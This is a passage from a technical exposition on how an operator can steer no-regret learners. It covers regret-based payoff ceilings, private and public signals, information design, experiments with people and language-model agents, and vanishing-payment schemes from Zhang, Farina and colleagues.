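The obedience constraints also apply to learners that never receive a message. Let $\mu(c, a)$ be the fraction of the first $T$ rounds in which the operator played $c$ and the learners played $a$. As with the correlated-equilibrium conditions, the left-hand side of each constraint is then at most the learner's average internal regret. If this regret vanishes for every learner, $\mu$ satisfies the constraints in the limit, so the operator's average payoff cannot stay above the program's optimum.

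This argument still holds if the operator changes its play over time, reacts to the learners or sends them messages, because none of this changes the payoffs in the constraints. Paying the learners does change those payoffs, so the ceiling applies only without payments. For a single learner, the program's optimum is the Stackelberg value, and the ceiling becomes the earlier theorem about learners with no swap regret from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*.

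Duality gives a version for finitely many rounds, as it did for the correlated Stackelberg value. If $w$ is the program's optimum, there are non-negative weights $\lambda_i(a_i, b)$ such that

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_0(c^t, a^t) \;\le\; w + \sum_i \sum_{a_i,\, b} \lambda_i(a_i, b)\, \frac{R_i^{\text{int}}(T)}{T}.$$

In the matching game, a weight of 1/3 on learner 1 replacing T with B and 1/3 on learner 2 replacing R with L is enough to establish an upper bound on the operator's average payoff. If each learner's internal regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds, that average is at most 0.334. The lower bound under the same conditions was −0.334. Both bounds are tight in the long run because learners with zero regret can follow either cycle.

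The distance between floor and ceiling varies a good deal from game to game:

| Game | Floor from a fixed commitment | Best case with public signals and Nash replies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Game with the bonus | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuge | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Learners want to match the operator, which wants them to differ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the game with the bonus, the operator has to pay it in at least a third of the rounds to be sure of (B, R). If the learners obeyed a public announcement of (B, R), the operator could stop paying and earn 1.

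The last row is Collina and colleagues' example showing that varying one's play can help. An operator that mixes evenly between its two actions makes both learners indifferent, so it could recommend 0 to one and 1 to the other and earn 1 every round. But without messages, the operator earned only about 1/2 by alternating against learners that used Blum and Mansour's method. The operator's earnings can therefore stay well below the ceiling against learners with low internal regret, even when it chooses its sequence with their rule in mind.

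### Why mean-based learners can break the ceiling

The ceiling relies on internal regret vanishing, which need not happen for a mean-based learner, so some of the obedience constraints may fail. In the three-column game from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, the ceiling is the Stackelberg value of 0, but the operator averaged 0.99 with its two-phase plan. Under that plan, Right occurs only together with Down. A learner told to play Right would therefore expect 1 from Mid and 0 from Right, and it would disobey. A mean-based learner plays Right anyway, because its running totals still include Mid's losses from the first phase.

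For learners that control only external regret, the weaker Hannan conditions replace the obedience constraints. *The Power of Signaling* calls recommendation schemes with constraints of this type "ex-ante private". In the three-column game with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the optimum under these weaker constraints is about 1.005, so the two-phase plan earns nearly the most possible against any no-regret learners.

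In the matching game, each learner has only two actions, so the two kinds of constraint coincide. The operator cannot get more than 1/3 in the long run, even against mean-based learners.

### What it costs to compute

The operator's program has one unknown for each joint action and one constraint for each possible replacement. Conitzer and Korzhyk conclude that solving it takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, for any number of players. However, the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

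An operator that sends no messages and hopes for its favourite Nash equilibrium faces a much harder problem. Conitzer and Korzhyk note that finding the followers' equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff is NP-hard, even after it has fixed its commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, find the same contrast when the operator can also promise payments. A linear program finds the best commitment for any number of followers if the operator can send private recommendations, but without them the problem is NP-hard even with two followers and only one action for the operator.

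Keeping the operator below the ceiling can also require a lot of computation. The learners that Collina and colleagues construct find a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game in every round. The paper proves that heavy computation is unavoidable in general, using a game in which the operator sees the learners' current mixtures and can collect whatever one of them would gain by switching to another action. Learners that hold this operator's payoff close to zero must at some point play an approximate Nash equilibrium. A fast method for holding the payoff there in every game would therefore also be a fast method for finding such equilibria, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

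Conitzer and Korzhyk tested how often correlation matters by solving the program for 50 games of each of several types, with ten actions per player. They counted how often the solution was a product distribution, in which all players' actions are independent and the recommendations reveal nothing.

| Type of game | Two followers | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs | 16% | 2% |
| Covariant payoffs | 64% | 68% |
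| Traveller's dilemma | 100% | 2% |
| Minimum effort | 100% | 100% |

Almost every solution used correlation in games with random payoffs, but none did in minimum-effort games, where each player's payoff depends on the least effort anyone makes. The percentages don't measure how much the operator would lose without correlation, and some games may have had an equally good uncorrelated solution that the solver did not return.

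### Several leaders

To let a group of players commit jointly, Conitzer and Korzhyk only have to drop the members' obedience constraints from the program and maximize a joint objective, such as the sum of the members' payoffs. But a member might do better by leaving the group and acting as a follower.

*Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019) adds a stage before the game, in which each leader in turn decides whether to stay in the group. Its examples include firms that form a price-setting cartel. The group publishes a recommendation scheme for every possible sequence of departures, and an agreement is stable if no leader gains by leaving. Stable agreements always exist, because the group can use the same correlated equilibrium of the whole game whoever leaves, so that leaving changes nothing. But some games have no agreement that remains stable after any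 sequence of departures and also leaves no way to make one remaining leader better off without hurting another.

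## Whether a signal alone restores the guarantee

In the matching game, private recommendations would be worth 1/3 per round to the operator if the learners obeyed them, but a learner can have low regret without obeying. The recommendations can change the operator's guarantee only if they reveal something about the operator's own random action.

### Learners can ignore the message

In D'Andrea's first game, the operator has a single action and wants (B, R), which is worth 1 to it. Suppose it tells the learners in every round to play B and R, but they play (T, L) anyway. The operator gets 0, while each learner earns 1. This is the highest payoff in the game, so no other strategy could have earned a learner more, even one that reacted to the messages.

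A message that carries no information about the operator's draw leaves every payoff unchanged. If the other learners ignore it, a learner loses nothing by ignoring it too. So any pattern of play compatible with low regret without messages remains compatible with it when the operator sends them. The operator's guarantee is its payoff in the worst such pattern, so the messages may add patterns but cannot raise the guarantee.

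When players disregard all recommendations and play a Nash equilibrium, game theorists call it a "babbling" equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, point out that the game in their experiment on recommendations has three, one for each of its Nash equilibria. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, use such play in a proof, where the players repeat a Nash equilibrium in every round and so have no regret. They also show that adding payments does not solve the problem if the operator fixes the total payment in advance.

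#### Regret when the message counts

One might object that a sensible learner should be judged on how well it uses its messages. Suppose learner $i$ sees a message $s_i^t$ from a finite set $S_i$ before it acts in round $t$. A stricter form of swap regret lets the replacement depend on the message:

$$R_i^{\text{msg}}(T) = \max_{\phi : S_i \times A_i \to A_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(\phi(s_i^t, a_i^t), a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t) \right].$$

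A learner can keep this regret low by running a separate copy of a swap-regret rule for each message. If each copy's regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds in which the learner uses it, the total is at most $\sqrt{|S_i|}$ times the regret of a single copy run for the whole game. Zhang, Farina and colleagues use a weaker version of this regret, which compares the learner's play with the best fixed rule for turning advice into actions.

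The stricter test does not help the operator in the first game. If the learners run a copy of D'Andrea's rule for each message, and every copy starts with T or L and breaks ties the same way, no copy ever has positive regret, so the learners play (T, L) in every round, whatever the messages.

For any commitment $y$, the learners can likewise ignore the messages and play the worst correlated equilibrium of $G_y$. If the messages are independent of the operator's action, no replacement that depends on them gains anything, so the guarantee does not rise. It does not fall either, because the new test still includes every replacement that ignores the message. The guarantee therefore stays at the correlated Stackelberg value.

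### Public signals

Now let the operator's message carry information about what it is about to do. It draws a public message $s$ with probability $t_s$ and then plays the mixture $y_s$. Learners with low regret in the new sense treat the rounds with each message as a separate game, and their play in those rounds approaches the correlated equilibria of $G_{y_s}$. In the worst case, the operator averages

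$$\sum_s t_s \min_{\mu \in \text{CE}(G_{y_s})} u_0(y_s, \mu) \;\le\; \sum_s t_s\, v_{\text{corr}} \;=\; v_{\text{corr}}.$$

Each term comes from one fixed commitment, as in the earlier bound for Nash replies, so the operator could do at least as well by always using the best of these commitments.

Public signals can even lower the guarantee. In the game with the bonus, an operator that pays the bonus in 40% of rounds without warning is sure of 0.76 per round in the long run, because learners who don't know when the bonus is coming respond to it in every round. If the operator announced each bonus in advance, the learners would play (B, R) in those rounds, which is worth 0.40 to the operator after the cost of the bonus, but they could go back to (T, L) in the others, and the guarantee would fall to 0.16.

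The bound assumes that the operator chooses how often it plays each action and that the learners have no other information about its draw. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study a different problem, in which investors already have private information about conditions that the sender of the public signal does not control. The sender plans for the worst response, and its best policy leads all investors to take the same action.

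### A private hint about the bonus

A learner may build up regret if it ignores a private message about the operator's draw. If it has to react to the message, the other learners may have to react to that learner, even if they see no message.

Suppose the operator sends learner 1 a private hint in 60% of rounds in the game with the bonus (3 to learner 1 for playing B, at a cost of 0.6 to the operator). The operator pays the bonus in 40% of the rounds with a hint and never in the others, so it pays in 24% of all rounds. Learner 2 receives no messages.

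After a hint, the chance of a bonus is 0.4, high enough that learner 1 plays B nearly every time, whatever learner 2 does. Learner 2 cannot tell which rounds have hints, but it faces B in at least about 60% of all rounds, so R beats L by at least about 0.2. Once learner 2 plays R nearly all the time, learner 1 does better with B even without a hint, because B matches R.

In the long run, the operator gets $1 - 0.6 \times 0.24 = 0.856$ per round, more than the limit of 0.8 for any fixed commitment or public signal. Without the hints, a bonus in 24% of rounds would be too rare to rule out (T, L). If both learners saw the hints, they could return to (T, L) in the rounds without one, and the operator's guarantee would be only 0.456.

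The operator can economize further. If it hints in just over half of the rounds and pays in just over a third of those, it pays in about a sixth of all rounds, and the floor approaches 0.9. With two possible messages for each learner, it can arrange a longer chain:

| Share of rounds | Message to learner 1 | Message to learner 2 | Chance of a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.33 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
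| 0.32 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Learner 1 plays B after message 1 because of the bonus. When learner 2 has message 1, learner 1 is slightly more likely than not to have message 1 too, so learner 2 plays R. When learner 1 has message 2, learner 2 is slightly more likely to have message 1 than message 2, so B is better for learner 1. This in turn makes R better for learner 2 after message 2. The operator pays in 14% of rounds and gets 0.916. With longer chains, the operator can bring its floor arbitrarily close to 1, its optimistic Stackelberg value.

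The margins at each link are thin, however, and mistakes early in the chain reduce the loss from later ones. If the operator again uses the single hint, and each learner's regret for any one replacement after any one message is at most 1,000 over a million rounds, the same duality calculation as for a fixed commitment gives the operator a guarantee of 0.75, no better than the best fixed commitment. Hinting in 66% of rounds and paying in 44% of those raises the guarantee to 0.78.

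The operator also depends on learner 1 judging its play separately for each message. If learner 1 has low internal regret only in the ordinary sense, it can ignore the messages, and the learners could hold the operator to −0.53, much worse than if the operator had never offered a bonus.

Such a scheme cannot work in some games. In D'Andrea's two games, the operator has nothing to reveal. In the refuge, the lion can hide forever without regret, no matter what the manager reveals.

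### Planning for the worst equilibrium

Economists study such schemes as information design, in which a designer decides what to tell the players about an uncertain "state" (here, the operator's own draw) but cannot control their actions. Much of this literature lets the designer pick its favourite equilibrium, while work on adversarial equilibrium selection assumes the players reach the one that is worst for the designer. *On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, 2020) characterizes the beliefs a designer can create, including players' beliefs about one another's beliefs, and applies the method to an investment game. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) solves the adversarial problem for a broad class of games.

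In Morris and colleagues' main example, two players decide whether to invest. Investing costs one player 7 and the other 8. Each investor gets 3 if the other also invests, and a further 9 if the state is good, which happens half the time. The designer wants as many investors as possible.

| What the designer can count on | Average number of investors |
|---|---|
| Private messages, best equilibrium | 1.9 |
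| Private messages, worst equilibrium | 1.5 |
| Public messages, worst equilibrium | 1.29 |
| No messages, worst equilibrium | 0 |

To reach 1.9, the designer always tells the cheaper investor to invest, and tells the other to invest whenever the state is good and in four fifths of the cases when it is bad. But with these messages, it is also an equilibrium for neither player ever to invest, because neither would want to invest alone.

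To guarantee a value close to 1.5, the designer has both players invest whenever the state is good and in nearly half of the bad cases. It does this by giving each player a private number. A player who sees 1 is almost sure that the state is good, and invests. A player who sees 2 knows that the other may have seen 1, which is enough to make investing worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to each higher number. Public messages help in this example but not in the operator's problem, because here the designer cannot change how often the state is good.

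#### Which games this covers

The designer can check on paper whether a game meets Morris and colleagues' condition for success, which they call sequential obedience. The designer imagines recommending the high action to the players one at a time, in a random order that may depend on the state. Each player must strictly gain on average from switching, assuming that only those earlier in the order have switched. In the game with the bonus, where B and R are the high actions, learner 2 gains 1 if it comes second and loses 1 if it comes first, so it must come second slightly more than half the time. Learner 1 then comes first slightly more than half the time and loses a little on average, which an equally small chance of the bonus offsets. If learner 1 always came first, the bonus would have to be worth more than 1 on average, as it must under a fixed commitment without messages.

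The theory covers games in which each player has two actions and the high action becomes more attractive as more of the others choose it. It also assumes a state in which the high action is best for every player whatever the others do, although Morris and colleagues say a weaker condition would suffice. The bonus never makes R dominant for learner 2, but making B dominant for learner 1 is enough to start the chain. If the players already know the state, the designer can be sure only of the smallest Nash equilibrium, the one with the fewest high actions, which is (T, L) in D'Andrea's first game.

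*Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) has a more favourable result for markets with very many small participants. In games with a weakly concave potential, such as quantity competition, the designer can choose its messages so that every equilibrium yields close to the highest total payoff that obedient players could achieve.

Morris and colleagues do not discuss learning rules, but their conclusion carries over to learners when the designer uses finitely many messages and repeated elimination of strictly dominated choices leaves a single outcome. We can then treat each rule for turning messages into actions as one action in a larger game. That game is dominance-solvable, so learners with low internal regret in it end up at its only correlated equilibrium. They don't need to reason about one another's beliefs, because keeping regret low leads them to drop dominated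 choices in the same order as the repeated elimination.

The number of messages matters more for learners than for players who reason, because a learner needs many rounds with each message to find out how to respond to it. Morris and colleagues' investment example uses infinitely many messages, and each numbered message must be very rare. An operator should therefore prefer a short chain of messages with wide margins, even if a longer one looks better in theory.

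*Informational Puts* (2024) shows that a designer who releases information over time can bring about its best outcome even in the worst equilibrium, whereas one-off messages generally do not. But the players in its model anticipate what the designer will reveal later if play moves away from that outcome. Regret compares past payoffs, so a no-regret learner has no reason to respond to a promise about future information.

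### Whether players follow recommendations in practice

Ordinary learning rules give little reason to expect that real learners will follow messages, which the theory allows them to ignore. In D'Andrea's first game, a learner that uses exponential weights does not favor B just because a message says "play B". If both learners start by playing each action with equal probability and always receive the same recommendation, they are as likely to settle on (T, L) as they would be without it.

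The learners also tend to drift away from the private scheme worth 1/3 in the matching game. Suppose each learner keeps a separate set of totals for each message, again starting with even odds. The operator draws (T, L), (B, R) or (T, R) with probability 1/3 each, so the messages form a chain L–T–R–B in which neighbours are drawn together. Early on, the totals for each message move towards whatever the totals for its neighbours favour. To a first approximation, a shared leaning towards one match grows 2.6 times as fast as a leaning towards obeying the messages (the ratio of the chain's two positive eigenvalues, 1.62 and 0.62). The learners will therefore usually settle on one match and ignore the messages, which leaves the operator with 0.

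#### Experiments with people

Duffy and Feltovich tested recommendations on 192 people, mostly students, who played a game of Chicken. Each player chose C or D. Both earned 7 if both chose C, and nothing if both chose D. If they chose differently, the player who chose D earned 9 and the other earned 3. Everyone played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The players knew the distribution from which the recommendations were drawn, and the instructions said that following a recommendation was optional.

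The experiment compared four kinds of recommendation. "Good" recommendations were drawn with equal probability from the three outcomes other than both players playing D. "Nash" recommendations were drawn with equal probability from the two outcomes in which one player plays D and the other C. "Bad" recommendations were drawn the same way 80% of the time, and otherwise told both players to play D. These three are all correlated equilibria. "Very good" recommendations told both players to play C 80% of the time. This is not one, because a player told to play C could gain by playing D.

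| Recommendations | Payoff if everyone obeyed | Share followed | Share expected if players ignored them | Payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 6.00 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 5.35 |

Without recommendations, players earned 5.39. When given good or Nash recommendations, players followed them well above chance, and more often in the last five rounds than overall. But both members of a pair followed good recommendations only 53% of the time, which helps explain why players earned barely more with them than without. The payoff differences between treatments were not statistically significant.

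The bad recommendations are the most relevant to an operator whose interests differ from the learners'. As with the good ones, following them was a best reply if the opponent did too, yet people followed them little more often than chance. The private scheme in the matching game has a similar defect, since it gives each learner an average payoff of 2/3 when either match would give it 1. Following a recommendation of (B, R) in the first game requires no such sacrifice, so people might well do it.

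An earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma, *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, points to another obstacle. People playing a similar game were reluctant to follow some recommendations, although they followed about 80% overall, according to Duffy and Feltovich. They played the intended equilibrium when their opponents were robots that always followed recommendations, even when another person received the robots' earnings. Their reluctance therefore came from doubt about what the opponent would do, not from a dislike of unequal payoffs.

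#### Language-model agents

A language model can interpret a recommendation, unlike exponential weights, so it may follow one before learning anything from payoffs. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5.x models, in games that other researchers had already run with people. Their model of play loosens the obedience constraints by allowing each player a limited gain from replacing each action. Overall, it fits play between AI models better than a standard model in which players make independent errors.

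That is weak evidence about obedience, because the constraints only describe play, and the experiment did not test whether the models follow recommendations. With two players and two actions each, the method also has four adjustable limits to fit three independent frequencies, so a close fit is unsurprising. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models' choices vary with the game, the model and the wording of the prompt, and that even strong models sometimes fail to pick the action with the highest payoff, so an operator could not assume that an agent that obeys in one market will obey in another.

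Other recent experiments give such agents different kinds of signal. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) shows each agent a single score for its similarity to its counterpart, and reports that such signals can induce cooperation. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), agents choose between Stag, which calls for coordination, and Hare. Each reads the others' announced choices and reasons in a public transcript, but a program alters what some agents announce, and nobody knows which. An operator's recommendations would raise the same issue of trust, since an agent that follows every message is easy to mislead.

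## Signals combined with vanishing payments

In the matching game, recommendations alone leave the operator's guarantee at −1/3, because the learners lose nothing by ignoring them. The operator can improve this guarantee by paying learners that comply. With unlimited money it could buy any outcome, so the question is how little it needs to spend. Zhang, Farina and colleagues call this the steering problem and prove that the average payment per round can shrink to zero.

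### The payment rule

In the basic setting, the learners' payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the operator wants them to play a target pure Nash equilibrium in which learner $i$ plays $d_i$. The operator knows the game and a bound $R(T)$ on each learner's regret over $T$ rounds. Every round it sets non-negative payments that depend on all the learners' actions, and regret includes these payments as well as payoffs. Steering succeeds if the average payment and the share of rounds spent off the target both go to zero as $T$ grows.

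For one-shot games, learner $i$ receives

$$p_i(a) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if every learner plays its target action,} \\ 1 + \alpha & \text{if } i \text{ does and some other learner does not,} \\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ does not.} \end{cases}$$

The small bonus $\alpha$ breaks ties. The extra 1 compensates a learner that keeps to its target action while others stray. In D'Andrea's first game, where the learners earn 1 each for matching and the operator wants (B, R), the learners' payoffs with payments included become:

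| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, $1+\alpha$ |
| B | $1+\alpha$, 0 | $1+\alpha$, $1+\alpha$ |

B now earns learner 1 at least $\alpha$ more than T whatever learner 2 does, and R has the same advantage for learner 2. In general, if the others play the target, $d_i$ was already a best reply and the bonus makes it strictly best. If any of them deviates, another action could gain learner $i$ at most 1 over $d_i$, and the compensation cancels that gain. Zhang, Farina and colleagues take the compensation term from Monderer and Tennenholtz, who used it to make an equilibrium weakly dominant without paying anything when everyone plays it.

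In the earlier version of this game, the operator incurred a cost of 0.6 each time it used the bonus action, even if the learners were already at (B, R). Here the operator offers a large payment in every round but owes it only when a learner deviates.

### The proof and the rate

Let $\delta_i^t$ be the probability that learner $i$ strays in round $t$. Straying costs it at least $\alpha$ compared with always playing $d_i$, so its regret is at least $\alpha \sum_t \delta_i^t$. Zhang, Farina and colleagues state $R(T)$ for rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Payoff and payment together never exceed $2 + \alpha$, so for $\alpha \le 1$ the unscaled regret is certainly below $4R(T)$. Adding up over $n$ learners gives

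$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_t \sum_i \delta_i^t \;\le\; \frac{4nR(T)}{\alpha T} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{where } \varepsilon = \frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

A learner's average payment is therefore at most $\alpha + \varepsilon/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the bonus and $\varepsilon/\alpha$ bounds the compensation for rounds in which others deviate. The distance from the target, which the paper measures as twice the share of rounds in which play differs from the target, is at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ makes both bounds $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, both bounds shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

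With two learners and $R(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the numbers are:

| Rounds | Bonus | Bound on average payment and on distance | Bound on total payment per learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.089 | 0.179 | 179,000 |
| 100 million | 0.028 | 0.057 | 5.7 million |

In the first game, the operator is guaranteed 0.46 per round, net of payments, over a million rounds and 0.83 over a hundred million. This guarantee approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, whereas the best fixed schedule of bonuses secured only 0.8. The operator needs no messages to achieve this, because (B, R) is a pure equilibrium.

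### Why the total cannot stay fixed

Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that the total payment must keep growing even as the average payment falls. Their proof uses a coordination game much like D'Andrea's first one. Suppose the operator has 100 to spend in total, and the learners play (T, L) in every round in which the payments on offer leave it an equilibrium. To stop (T, L) from being an equilibrium, the operator must offer some learner more than 1 for switching alone. That learner then switches and collects the money. This can happen fewer than 100 times, so the learners spend all the other rounds at (T, L), and their average regret still vanishes. With a larger budget it can happen more times, but still only finitely many.

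### Why some targets need advice

Payments without messages also fail for some equilibria. In another example from Zhang, Farina and colleagues, two players earn 1 each for matching and lose 1 each otherwise, and the operator wants their total payoff to be as low as possible. The operator's best equilibrium is for each player to toss a coin. But the players can respond to each round's payments with a Nash equilibrium of the game those payments create, choosing a pure equilibrium if one exists. They then have no regret, and in every round either their total payoff is high or the operator pays a substantial amount.

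The matching game has the same problem. Payments alone can steer the learners to either match, which raises the operator's guarantee from −1/3 to 0 but no further. The operator earns 1 only at (T, R), and learners that play a match whenever it is an equilibrium will not play (T, R) unless the operator makes both matches unstable. Doing so requires offers above 1 at the mismatches, which cancel the gain from (T, R).

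### Recommendations as part of a larger game

To reach such outcomes, Zhang, Farina and colleagues add recommendations to the game. Each learner then chooses a rule that assigns an action to every recommendation, such as "always obey". If the recommendations come from a correlated equilibrium, obeying is a best reply to everyone else obeying. "Everyone obeys" is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, even when the recommended actions are random. The operator can use payments to steer the learners towards it, as it did with (B, R).

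However, the compensation has to be larger than in the first game. In the matching game, suppose the operator recommends (T, L), (B, R) and (T, R) with equal probability, and learner 2 plays R whatever it hears. When learner 1 hears "T", it could earn 1 by playing B. If it obeys, it gets nothing from the game, and it receives the compensation of 1 only when learner 2 was told to play L, which is half the time. Obeying is therefore worth $1/2 + \alpha$, and learner 1 will disobey.

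A compensation of 2 is always enough. One unit covers whatever the learner could gain against a player that disobeys. The other makes up for cases in which obeying would have paid off if that player had obeyed too. For enlarged games, Zhang, Farina and colleagues use a more exact rule. The learner receives what its action would have earned had the others obeyed, minus what it did earn, plus an amount that keeps the payment from being negative.

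### What this does for the matching game

Use the same two learners, with unscaled regret of at most $4\sqrt{T}$ for not always obeying. Each learner then disobeys at most $4\sqrt{T}/\alpha$ times. Each act of disobedience costs the operator at most 1 in its own payoff and 2 in compensation, and the bonuses cost $2\alpha$ per round. Its average is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{3} - 2\alpha - \frac{24}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}.$$

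The operator can save the bonus altogether by adjusting the draw. If it recommends (T, R) a little less often than each match, a learner that hears "T" or "R" is more likely than not to be in a match, so it strictly prefers to obey. The recommendations now break the ties, and the operator pays only compensation. With the best choice of bonus or draw in each case, it can count on the following averages:

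| Rounds | With a bonus | With an adjusted draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| 100 million | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For the million-round figure, the draw has probabilities of about 0.385 for each match and 0.23 for (T, R). A compensation of 2 is still needed, because without it the learners could start ignoring the messages again.

The operator's long-run guarantees in the matching game are thus:

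| | No payments | Vanishing payments |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | −1/3 | 0 |
| Private recommendations | −1/3 | 1/3 |

In the refuge game, no adjustment of the draw can make the lion strictly prefer an open place, so the manager needs the bonus. Suppose the manager pays the lion 0.01 for going where it is told and the photographer 0.01 for staying at home, and promises each a further 2 whenever it complies and the other does not. Both then strictly prefer to comply, and the manager can count on a long-run payoff of 0.98 instead of 0.

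### Games with several moves

Many negotiations and auctions unfold over several moves, and the operator sees only the moves the players make, not what a seller would have done after an offer that nobody made. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that if the operator could observe complete strategies, it could steer at the same $T^{-1/4}$ rate with no single payment above 3. When it sees only the path of play, no constant cap on payments works for every game.

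The counterexample is a version of the stag hunt with $n$ players. One player, chosen at random, usually acts alone and earns 1/2 for Hare or 0 for Stag. With probability $1/(n+1)$, all the players move in turn instead. Each earns 1 if everyone chooses Stag, but the game ends as soon as one player chooses Hare, and everyone earns 0. Everyone playing Stag and everyone playing Hare are both equilibria, and the operator wants the first.

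Suppose everyone plays Hare. The operator could pay a player for choosing Stag when that player acts alone, but the operator would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to Stag. Otherwise, a payment is useful only when a player moves first in the group and chooses Stag, and the next player chooses Hare. This happens so rarely that the payment must be about $n/2$ to have any effect. With 100 players, that is 50 times the highest payoff in the game.

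Steering is possible again if individual payments may grow with the length of the game. With regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the largest payment offered grows like $T^{1/8}$ and the average payment shrinks extremely slowly, like $T^{-1/8}$. For a game with 16 possible endings, the theorem applies only from about 4.3 billion rounds, where its bound on the average payment is still 2 per round. The bound falls to 0.1 only at about $10^{20}$ rounds.

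Steering worked far better in the paper's experiments. Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested four games: three-player Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker), a smuggling game with bribes, a small version of Battleship, and a contest between two drivers for passengers. The learners used CFR+, a standard regret-minimizing method. The operator computed the best equilibrium in advance, made no payments for ten rounds, and then began steering. It kept the maximum payment fixed and adjusted the bonus to the observed distance from the target. In most cases, a maximum payment of 8 or less brought the learners to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Larger payments worked faster but cost more.

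These results come from one learning method that was not designed to resist the operator, while the theorem covers every rule that meets the regret bound. An operator that knows its learners use something like CFR+ can therefore expect much better outcomes than the theorem guarantees, but the experiments provide no guarantee against other rules.

### Payments that continue

So far the payments have only held the learners at an outcome they would accept anyway. It may also be worth paying them permanently to accept one they would otherwise leave. Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the linear program for recommendations to find the best combination. Let $q_i(a_i)$ be the average amount per round that learner $i$ receives for obeying the recommendation $a_i$. The operator maximizes

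$$\sum_{c,a} \mu(c,a)\, u_0(c,a) - \sum_i \sum_{a_i} q_i(a_i)$$

subject to $q_i(a_i) \ge 0$ and, for every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_{c,a_{-i}} \mu(c,a_i,a_{-i}) \left[ u_i(c,b,a_{-i}) - u_i(c,a_i,a_{-i}) \right] \le q_i(a_i).$$

Whatever a learner would gain by disobeying, the operator now has to pay it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example with one follower in which this helps:

| Follower's reply | Payoffs if the operator plays Top (operator's first) | Payoffs if the operator plays Bottom |
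|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The operator wants Bottom against Left, but it can earn more than 0 only by committing to both a mixture and payments. If it plays Top a third of the time and promises to pay the follower 1 whenever Bottom meets Left, all three replies are worth 2/3 to the follower. The follower breaks the tie in the operator's favour, and the operator earns 1/3 after payments. Against a learner, the operator should make Left strictly better. Promising 1.03 makes Left better by 0.02 and still leaves the operator 0.313.

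The duality weights used for the ceiling show when continuing payments can help. Spending 1 on a learner relaxes that learner's obedience constraints by 1, and the weights measure how much the operator gains from this. Payments can raise the operator's long-run value only if the weights for some recommended action add up to more than 1. In the matching game they are 1/3, so the operator should pay no more than it takes to keep the learners on the recommended actions, and its maximum long-run value remains 1/3.

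Some settings may rule out vanishing payments. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) considers an operator that commits to its signals and payments before it sees an uncertain state of the world, and pays the same amount in every state. It concludes that steering in all games requires constant payments.

### When the operator does not know the payoffs

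An operator that misjudges a learner's payoffs may offer a bonus too small to influence the learner. With one learner and no payments, the operator may be unable to find out the payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that an operator can find them out by paying the learners, whatever no-regret rules the learners use.

The method lowers the payment for whichever action the learner is playing and raises the others, keeping the sum fixed. Raising the payment for one action until the learner switches to it is unreliable, because past payments still influence the learner. Suppose two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.3 to the learner, and the payments start at 1 each. The payments will average out near 0.75 and 1.25, where both actions are worth 1.55 in total. The difference between the average payments is then the difference between the payoffs, which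 is all the operator needs.

With several learners, the operator studies one at a time. It sends that learner a special signal, tells each of the others which action to play, and pays them 2 for obeying. Each signal has a separate record, so success in one part of the experiment does not affect the next. Without separate records, a learner that had done unusually well could behave arbitrarily for a long time without building up regret.

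Once it has the estimates, the operator solves the linear program with payments and steers the learners to the solution, adding a bonus large enough to cover its estimation errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that when the operator has no actions of its own, its average comes within order $T^{-1/4}$ of the program's optimum. They also construct learners that prevent it from doing better in the long run, even if it knows the game, so the optimum is the most that an operator with private signals and payments can guarantee.

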